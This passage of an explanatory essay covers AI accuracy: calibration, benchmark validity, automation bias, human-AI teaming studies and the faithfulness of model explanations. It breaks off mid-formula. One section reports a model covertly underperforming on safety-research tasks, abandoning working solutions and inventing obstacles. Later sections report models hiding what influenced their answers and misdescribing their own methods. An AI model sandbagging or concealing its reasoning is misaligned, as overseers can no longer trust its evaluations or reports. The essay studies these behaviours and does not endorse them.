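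Here nₖ is the number of answers in row k, N is the total number of answers, aₖ is the share of row k's answers that are correct, and cₖ is the stated confidence for that row. The result is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 percentage points.

Overconfidence like this defeats the penalty rule. If a tester sets the threshold at 85%, the model will give every answer it rates at 90%. Only 80% of those are right, so the model will lose a third of a point per answer on average.

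Training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after it had learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In an example from OpenAI's post, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know", whereas a model with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

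Calibration can't replace accuracy either. A tool that gave each of the 10,000 people in the first example a 2% chance of disease would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help find the 200 who are ill. Calibration also doesn't show that an answer is well grounded. The tool that responds to the portable scanner could be well calibrated as long as its hospital kept using that scanner in the same way. And a well-calibrated percentage protects patients only if doctors respond to it sensibly.

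### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

A benchmark is valid if its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. A test called "medical reasoning" might measure recall of textbook sentences, and a high score would then show little about how a model handles an unusual patient.

One weakness of an accuracy score is its answer key. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer marked wrong may be valid but missing from the list of accepted answers. Marking can also err in the other direction, because language models grade several popular benchmarks and may mark a confident bluff as correct. Li and colleagues add that test makers tend to use facts that are easy to find online, in languages with plenty of text, so a high score may show agreement with the best-indexed sources rather than accuracy across the whole subject.

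A model may also be tested under different conditions from those in which it is used. AA-Omniscience gives models no search tool, because it is meant to measure what they can answer from training alone. A lawyer choosing a research product that searches a case database would learn only part of what matters from that score.

Most benchmarks report success on single attempts, whereas users often need a system to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on repeated attempts and on close variants of a task. Part of the drop is simple arithmetic, since a system that succeeds 97% of the time on each of four independent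 tasks gets all four right only 89% of the time, but it still affects users who repeat similar tasks all day.

Good test scores may not carry over to ordinary work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Tasks from one organisation are a narrow sample, but buyers need this kind of evidence.

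A model's score can depend on the stated purpose of a task. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks presented as research into AI capabilities. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without saying that it was holding back. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

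OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. It thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. Whatever the cause, someone who saw only the 10% would have underestimated what the model could do, because people normally assume that a system is doing its best on a test, and this model was not.

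### Is accuracy different from truth?

All these problems concern how people measure accuracy and what they infer from it. Li and colleagues make a more radical claim under the heading "Accuracy is not truth". They argue that because a language model predicts which words are likely to come next, greater accuracy makes its output more plausible but not better justified.

Their best example is the false citation. A chatbot asked for sources may cite an article that does not exist, with real scholars as authors, a real journal and a title that suits the topic. Each part comes from the training data and would pass a check on its own. They conclude that more accurate training data cannot solve the problem, because nothing in how the model produces text ensures that the combination is true.

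Kalai and colleagues agree that clean data would not be enough. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays do not. Their mathematical analysis implies that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same rule applies to other facts that follow no pattern. Citations fit this explanation less well, since authors and journals usually mention a publication in many places. For these errors, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

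The 2025 preprint "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that producing text word by word is no more statistically significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time. A system that looked up a fixed set of answers, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use for anything else. Later training can also change how a model arrives at an answer. In ten separate trials reported in the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in text before answering, spelled out the word and correctly found one.

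The argument that accuracy only improves plausibility also treats two kinds of success as one. Li and colleagues write that people judge accuracy by "token prediction success or benchmark alignment", where tokens are the pieces of text that a model predicts. Scoring a model on text prediction does reward plausibility. But a benchmark compares finished answers with reference answers, and a model that improves on a fair test of capital cities gets more capitals right. The false citation shows that checking the parts of a reference is a bad test. It would fail any test that looked up the whole reference, so it doesn't show that accuracy has nothing to do with truth.

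Mathematics provides a stronger counterexample. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's language model. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they record in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

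People can accept the result without knowing how Claude produced those lines. The proof would be just as good if a model had found it by luck after a million failures. People do have to confirm that the checking program works and that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but both take far less work than following the proof. Li and colleagues require justified reasoning or verifiable knowledge, and by that standard this language model output is as well grounded as any.

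So how a system produces its output does not settle whether the output is justified. The proof does support the more modest claim that accuracy and grounding are different. The case for believing the proof does not depend on Claude's success rate on mathematics problems, and a high success rate would not have been enough without the check.

Few outputs come with a check like this. A biopsy can confirm what a scan-reading tool reports, but only later and at some risk to the patient. Until then, the doctor must rely on the tool's track record and on evidence about what it responds to. Legal citations fall in between, because anyone with a database can check in a minute whether a case exists but must read it to learn whether it supports the argument. People often skip even the easy check. Voss cites a public tracker that by June 2026 had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations,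 up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court ordered lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations to pay more than $110,000.

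## Do people rely more wisely on more accurate systems?

If the accuracy paradox holds, lawyers will check their citations even less as chatbots improve, and the errors that remain will do more harm. Li and colleagues reason that users who see a high overall score assume that each answer is reliable.

"More harm" could mean more harm per error or more harm in total. An error does more harm if nobody catches it, so each remaining error may well be more dangerous. But a more accurate system is worse overall only if total harm also rises. Li and colleagues support their prediction with citations rather than new data.

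### The arithmetic of the paradox

Let *a* be the system's accuracy and *v* the share of its wrong answers that the user catches. The undetected errors, as a share of all answers, are then

(1 − *a*)(1 − *v*)

Here is how that works out for three imaginary versions of the scan-reading tool:

| Accuracy *a* | Errors caught *v* | Wrong results per 1,000 scans | Undetected per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
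| 90% | 60% | 100 | 40 |
| 95% | 10% | 50 | 45 |
| 99% | 10% | 10 | 9 |

The second version is slightly less safe than the first, because the doctors using it have almost stopped checking. The third is much safer than either, although its doctors are just as careless as the second's.

In general, replacing a system that has accuracy *a*₀ and catch rate *v*₀ with one that has *a*₁ and *v*₁ increases undetected errors when

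(1 − *v*₁)/(1 − *v*₀) > (1 − *a*₀)/(1 − *a*₁)

The left side is the factor by which the users' miss rate grows, and the right side is the factor by which the system's errors shrink. If a new version halves the errors, the inequality holds only if users become more than twice as likely to miss each one. In the table, the miss rate rises from 40% to 90%, a factor of 2.25, which is just enough.

The paradox arises only when users are careful to begin with and the improvement in accuracy is modest, because users can't miss more than all the errors. With the first version of the tool, 4% of results are errors that users miss, so any replacement with an accuracy above 96% is safer by this count even if nobody checks it. If users caught less than half of the errors to begin with, their miss rate can't double, so halving the error rate can't lead to more undetected errors.

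Li and colleagues worry that when a system is wrong only 0.1% or 0.2% of the time, users will struggle to tell which answers are wrong. They will, but even if users caught none of the errors of a system that is wrong 0.1% of the time, a 90% accurate system would be safer only if its users caught more than 99% of its mistakes. The worry could still be justified if the rare errors were far more serious, but each would have to do more than 40 times as much damage as an error by the first version of the tool.

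To test whether the paradox holds for a real product, researchers would have to measure *a* and *v* for the old and new versions, with similar users and cases, and record how serious the missed errors were. Measuring *v* is difficult when errors are rare. At 99% accuracy, researchers need about 10,000 answers to observe 100 mistakes, unless they plant some. If *v* falls, people may be checking less, or the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Recording how long people spend on each case helps to distinguish these explanations.

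### What accuracy figures do to reliance

Psychologists studied the general problem, which they call automation bias, long before chatbots. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of error it produces. People commit errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when a doctor treats a healthy patient after a false alarm. They commit errors of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, such as when a doctor overlooks a tumour that the tool failed to detect. Frequent false alarms, by contrast, tend to make people stop using the aid.

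*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that accuracy figures change behaviour. In its first experiment, 1,994 Americans recruited online predicted whether people at 40 speed-dating events would want to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. They had built four models that reached those accuracies on earlier data, but chose events for which all four made the same predictions, so the groups differed only in what they were told about accuracy.

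People who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who were told 60%, 70% or nothing. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the events so far, and the stated accuracy then explained only about 1.4%. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

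Two further experiments varied the accuracy people observed. In one, with 757 participants, telling people that the model was 90% rather than 60% accurate no longer had a significant effect once they had seen it get only 55% right. In the other, with 1,042 participants, observed accuracy affected reliance whatever the stated accuracy was. The data also fit an explanation in which people compare the model's record with their own and follow it more if it is doing better.

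Most of this behavior is sensible, since people should follow a system more often if it is right more often, and they corrected for a misleading figure when they had better information. But users of a medical tool rarely receive a scorecard after 20 cases, so the advertised figure may influence them for longer. The experiments also measured only how often people followed the model. As *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, users who accept everything an accurate system suggests will do well even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad. Appropriate reliance requires that ability, so a test of appropriate reliance has to count the errors users accept separately.

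Li and colleagues cite *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), among other works, for the paradox. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023), an earlier outline by the same team, describes the kind of game they used. A player either keeps some money or hands it to a stranger. If the player hands it over, the amount triples and the stranger either returns half or keeps everything. Before one round, the player receives advice based on the stranger's past decisions, labelled as coming from an expert or from an AI.

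Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, which often left them worse off and sometimes harmed others. This is good evidence of over-reliance but weak evidence for the paradox, because the effect came from the label "AI" and not from any increase in accuracy.

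*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) varied the quality of AI advice directly, and its results go against the paradox. In the experiment, participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. A good AI adviser improved their judgements whether or not they knew how good it was. A poor adviser made their judgements worse than they were without help, but only when participants hadn't been told about its quality. They had expected the AI to be capable, so they relied on it too much when it wasn't.

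### The recruiters who fell asleep at the wheel

The experiment most often cited as evidence for the paradox is in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. The paper starts from a model of a recruiter who can either trust an AI's signal about a candidate or pay a cost *C* to find out the truth. The recruiter investigates only when the chance of a mistake, given the signal, is above *C*. With a useless AI, the recruiter investigates every candidate and makes no mistakes. A perfect AI also leads to no mistakes, but any AI in between leads to some, so a better AI can produce worse decisions.

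The result depends on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth, which is why a useless AI does so well in the model. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this is a simplification. The recruiter in the model also behaves rationally, accepting a small risk of error to save effort. That is a problem mainly when someone else bears the risk, as a patient does when a doctor saves 40 seconds.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applicants' real scores came from an international survey of adult skills. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AI tools, which were right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Those with a tool knew how accurate it was and had eight practice rounds with it. The main analysis covers the last 32 applications and leaves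 out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| How often they followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

(These are approximate, because they combine the control group's averages with estimated effects.)

Recruiters with the 75% tool did one percentage point better than those with the 85% tool, a gap that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's main finding uses a different measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence on a 10-point scale. On that measure, recruiters with the 75% tool scored about 0.2 points higher, with a *p*-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the statistical controls.

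The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite match the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% tool spent about 10 seconds longer. So the worse tool made people more careful, but there is no sign that the better one made them less careful than usual.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. If the recruiters with the 85% tool had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%. By this standard, they relied on the tool too little. Even the recruiters with the perfect tool overruled it in about 15% of cases, and were wrong each time. Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that one tool had performed "very well" and made "a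 few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Nobody can tell which words mattered, and Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the difference in accuracy again.

The experiment does show that a large improvement in a tool can fail to improve the final decisions. The tool's error rate fell from 25% to 15%, but the recruiters' error rate stayed at about 25%. For someone buying such a tool, that is nearly as important as the paradox would be.

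### A good medical model in the hands of the public

Improvements can also disappear when people rely on a system too little, or don't give it the information it needs. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

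When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

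The transcripts show where communication between users and models failed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, of which about a third were right, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

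Over-reliance explains little of this, because many participants received the right answer and did not use it. The trial also shows that accuracy scores can be poor predictors of results with real users. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted those of the participants.

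The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) announced the results in February, but the models date from 2024. A current model might ask better questions and so recover some of what was lost in the conversation, but people might still not choose the right condition from its suggestions.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

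The second comparison is demanding, because an organisation doesn't always know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. Still, the average covers opposite results. The combination beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of those experiments show the difference. In each, the AI was right 73% of the time:

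| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. For example, people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding which of the AI's judgments to reject. If they are right, human review is most likely to make results worse when the AI is most accurate, because that is when people are most likely to be worse than the AI at the task.

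These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), an automated update of the meta-analysis, found the same pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons, people working with AI did better on average than people working alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, by a slightly wider margin than before (*g* = −0.35). Results varied a great deal between experiments in both reviews, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

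Some recent experiments separate the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong, as measuring *v* requires. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions where the model was right. On the 76 where it was wrong, people did no worse than without help, but they adopted the model's wrong answers more than half the time. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, reports on a Wharton School paper in which people did better with AI when it was right but significantly worse when it was wrong.

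How wisely people rely on an AI can depend on what it shows them. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI's verdict tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. Other raters saw only the evidence the AI had found. When the AI was right, they were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% without help. When it was wrong, they did about as well as without help (64% against 62%).

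*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a clear success. People answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own, and people working with GPT-4o did better than either people or GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, did far worse than GPT-4o when the two worked alone, but the gap shrank dramatically once each had a human partner. As with the recruiters, the stronger model's advantage counted for less when people were involved, though this result is more encouraging because the human partners made up for much of what the weaker model lacked.

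Practice may also affect how wisely people rely on AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments did not give people a good chance to learn when the AI was wrong. In experiments that told participants how their decisions had turned out, people and AI together did somewhat better, though the evidence is tentative. In many real jobs, people don't find out how their decisions turned out until months later, if at all.

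### Why the most accurate AI may not make the best team

Gagan Bansal and colleagues explained why a more accurate AI may not improve a team's performance, even if users are careful and rational. They considered a person who either accepts an AI's recommendation or does the task without it. Improving the AI on cases the person would have handled anyway adds nothing to the team's results. The AI's contribution depends on how good it is on the cases where the person accepts its advice, and on whether the person can tell when to accept it.

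Suppose a doctor reads scans with 90% accuracy and has time to read 100 out of every 1,000. Tool A is 95% accurate, and its errors are scattered at random. Tool B is 92% accurate, but all 80 of its errors are on scans of the 100 patients who have pacemakers. A doctor using tool B can read those 100 scans, get 90 of them right and leave the other 900 to the tool, for an overall accuracy of 99%. A doctor using tool A doesn't know which scans to read. On a random 100, the doctor gets 90 right where the tool would have got 95, so together they are 94.5% accurate, slightly less than the tool alone.

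Doctors do better with the less accurate tool because they can predict its errors. For the same reason, an update can make a tool more accurate and still harm patients. If the new version of tool B reads pacemaker scans well but makes a few mistakes on other scans, doctors who keep checking only the pacemaker scans will miss the new errors until they learn where they occur.

Real tools are rarely as tidy as tool B, and Bansal and colleagues found that the benefit of training an AI for the team rather than for accuracy depended on the user's skill and how serious mistakes were. Their argument also differs from the accuracy paradox because it doesn't depend on users becoming lazy, and its remedy is to make errors easier to anticipate rather than to make the tool worse.

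### When does human checking add anything?

Human reviewers catch some wrong answers, but they also overrule some right ones. Let *w* be the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules, and suppose that every wrong answer the reviewer catches gets corrected. The final accuracy is then *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*v*. This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if

*v*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

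To improve on a tool that is 75% accurate, a reviewer must be more than 3 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. For a tool that is 95% accurate, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely, and for one that is 99% accurate, more than 99 times. A reviewer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones is equally likely to overrule either, and so lowers the accuracy of any tool that is right more than half the time. So as AI improves, even reviewers who never lose concentration have to become much more discerning just to avoid making its answers less accurate.

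Medicine may be reaching this point in some tasks. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% correctly, and physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36% correctly. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

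The comparison of AI with physicians doesn't show what they would achieve together. But the formula gives an idea of how hard it would be for a physician to help. Suppose a physician reviewing the hard cases could correct 36% of the AI's mistakes, the same rate at which physicians solved such cases alone. The review would raise accuracy only if the physician overruled fewer than about 7% of the AI's correct diagnoses. Physicians who always chose their own diagnosis over the AI's would overrule far more than that.

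Accurate tools can still help doctors. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. According to results published in 2025, radiologists with AI support detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms hardly changed. The trial compared AI support with none, so it can't show whether a more accurate AI would make radiologists careless. It does show that people and AI can do better than people alone in ordinary practice when the work is divided deliberately. Only 3 of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed had tried a fixed division of tasks.

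When missing a disease is much worse than a false alarm, a second reader who looks only for missed disease may be worth having even if total errors increase.

Human checking works best when the reviewer knows something that the system does not. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, and that users need a healthy amount of both. Less trust makes people reject good and bad advice alike, which raises both *v* and *w*. It helps more if people can identify reasons not to rely on a particular answer. For example, a doctor who hears that the hospital has begun using its portable scanner for every patient has reason to question a whole series of alerts, even though the tool's record gives no cause to doubt them. A doctor who only looks at the same image again, with less skill than the tool, usually has no such reason,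 even where the law requires human oversight.

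## Does interpretability help people judge an answer?

An explanation could give a reviewer a reason for doubt that a second look at the same image can't. If the scan-reading tool showed that marks left by the portable scanner had triggered an alert, the doctor would know to disregard it. This works only if the explanation accurately describes how the tool reached its answer and the doctor notices the problem. Experiments show that both conditions often fail.

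People use "transparency" to mean at least three things. Disclosure is information about a whole system, such as what data its developers trained it on and where it performs badly. An explanation of one output gives the reason for that output, such as why a tool flagged a particular patient. Insight into a model's internal workings is knowledge of its computation, such as which internal signals respond to scanner marks.

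A hospital can have any of these without the others. A doctor can't learn from a detailed manual why the tool flagged a particular patient, and a clear explanation of one alert doesn't show whether anyone tested the tool on similar patients. Li and colleagues add that transparency is normally limited to disclosing a system's components, which doesn't let users trace an answer. Some developers also withhold information they could disclose. Users of o1, an OpenAI model, reported warnings or blocked accounts after asking for its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem.

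### Four ways to explain an output

Some models are simple enough to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A judge can apply the list by hand and see which facts it ignores. Because the list is the model itself, the judge doesn't need a separate explanation, which might describe the model wrongly.

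For models that nobody can read, developers often compute feature attributions afterwards, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A method called LIME makes many altered copies of an input, such as a scan with patches greyed out, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula describes the model's behaviour only near that one input.

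Another common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose a tool estimates a 10% risk of disease for a patient with no symptoms, 30% with a fever, 20% with a cough and 60% with both. Adding the fever first raises the estimate by 20 points, and adding it after the cough raises it by 40, so the fever's score is the average, 30. The cough's score is the average of 10 and 30, which is 20. The two scores add up to the whole rise from 10% to 60%. But the doctor can't tell from the two scores that the combination matters more than either symptom alone.

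Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the written reasoning can influence the answer, but it may leave out other things that influenced it.

Researchers can also analyse a model's internal activity. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits that activity into separate components, and researchers label each with the kind of text that triggers it. Other tools are models trained to describe the activity in ordinary language.

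### Do people have to give up accuracy?

Li and colleagues argue that the pursuit of accuracy often reduces interpretability, because larger and more complex models are harder to trace. Rudin disputes that this trade-off is general. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation computed afterwards can't match the original model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. If a simple explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the model in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

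Rudin's second argument is that opaque models are often no more accurate. On well-prepared tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences, simple models tend to match complicated ones. The short list of rules was about as accurate on data from Florida as COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula. Rudin expects this because many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and a simple one is likely to be among them. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

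The trade-off is more serious for images, sound and text, where a single pixel or sound sample means little by itself. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that show similar parts of known pictures as the reason for a label, with little loss of accuracy. A neural network still determines what counts as similar, so a doctor can see the comparison but not the reason for it. For open-ended language tasks, no model whose workings a person can follow performs nearly as well as a large language model.

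In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London considers cases where an opaque system is more accurate, and argues that doctors should judge AI tools as they should judge treatments, by how well they perform in trials. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it helps. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment that has succeeded in trials deserves more confidence than one that merely makes sense. London's view fits well with computational reliabilism, which also bases justified belief on a process's record rather than on whether people can follow its steps.

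Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) apply similar reasoning to regulation in *Beyond Explainability*. Because explanations can be expensive or misleading, they want regulators to rely more on validation, which means testing before and after release whether a system's outputs are reliable and consistent. They warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and would still require explanations where affordable and useful.

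A case from the 1990s shows the strengths of both sides. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the others at home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. Using the rule to send those patients home could have killed some of them. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but the researchers rejected it because it might have learned the same pattern where nobody could see it.

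Testing the models on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those records had the same pattern. A trial in which the model actually decided who went home would have exposed it, but would also have harmed patients. London's standard is safe only if people test the decisions a tool leads to, as they do with drugs, and not just its predictions. With a readable model, experts can find some faults before anyone gets hurt.

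### Do explanations report what produced the answer?

An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a neural network. They replaced what the network had learned with random numbers, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same heat maps. Those maps mostly reflected outlines in the picture, so they could not have shown what the network had learned.

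Models can also misdescribe their own methods. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

The best-known test of written reasoning uses planted hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results across six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

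Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to a model's size. The kind of hint mattered too:

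| What the hint claimed | How often models acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model itself had chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to mention the influences that people might be reluctant to admit, such as deferring to an authority or sticking to an earlier answer.

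These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying the same 10,276 responses differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The figures are more useful for comparing models within one study than for measuring how honest AI reasoning is.

Many products show users only the final answer, which reveals much less than the reasoning text. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

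Hints can also reach a model indirectly, for example when an AI assistant looks through a user's email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested matters, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees. They also gave the models evidence of the user's views, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as the user's messages, from which the model had to infer the views. This evidence appeared in the user's request or in a search tool's results.

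When an answer agreed with the user, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. In all 15 models, the reasoning did so less often when the information about the user came through a tool, and less often when the model had to infer it. The difference between the two channels ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. Some answers might have agreed with the user anyway, although the researchers excluded questions on which the model took a firm position without any information about the user. The result is still worrying for people who read the reasoning, because an answer shaped by someone's old emails looks much like independent advice.

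Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints. Models that reason at length were more faithful than others, but not completely faithful.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Even when reasoning leaves nothing out, a reader may not be able to see which parts of it made a difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by stopping a model at each step of a mathematics problem and having it finish 50 times from there. Let *V* be the share of these runs that reach the model's original answer when they start just before a step, and *Q* the share when they start just after it. The importance of the step is then

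*A* = *Q* − *V*

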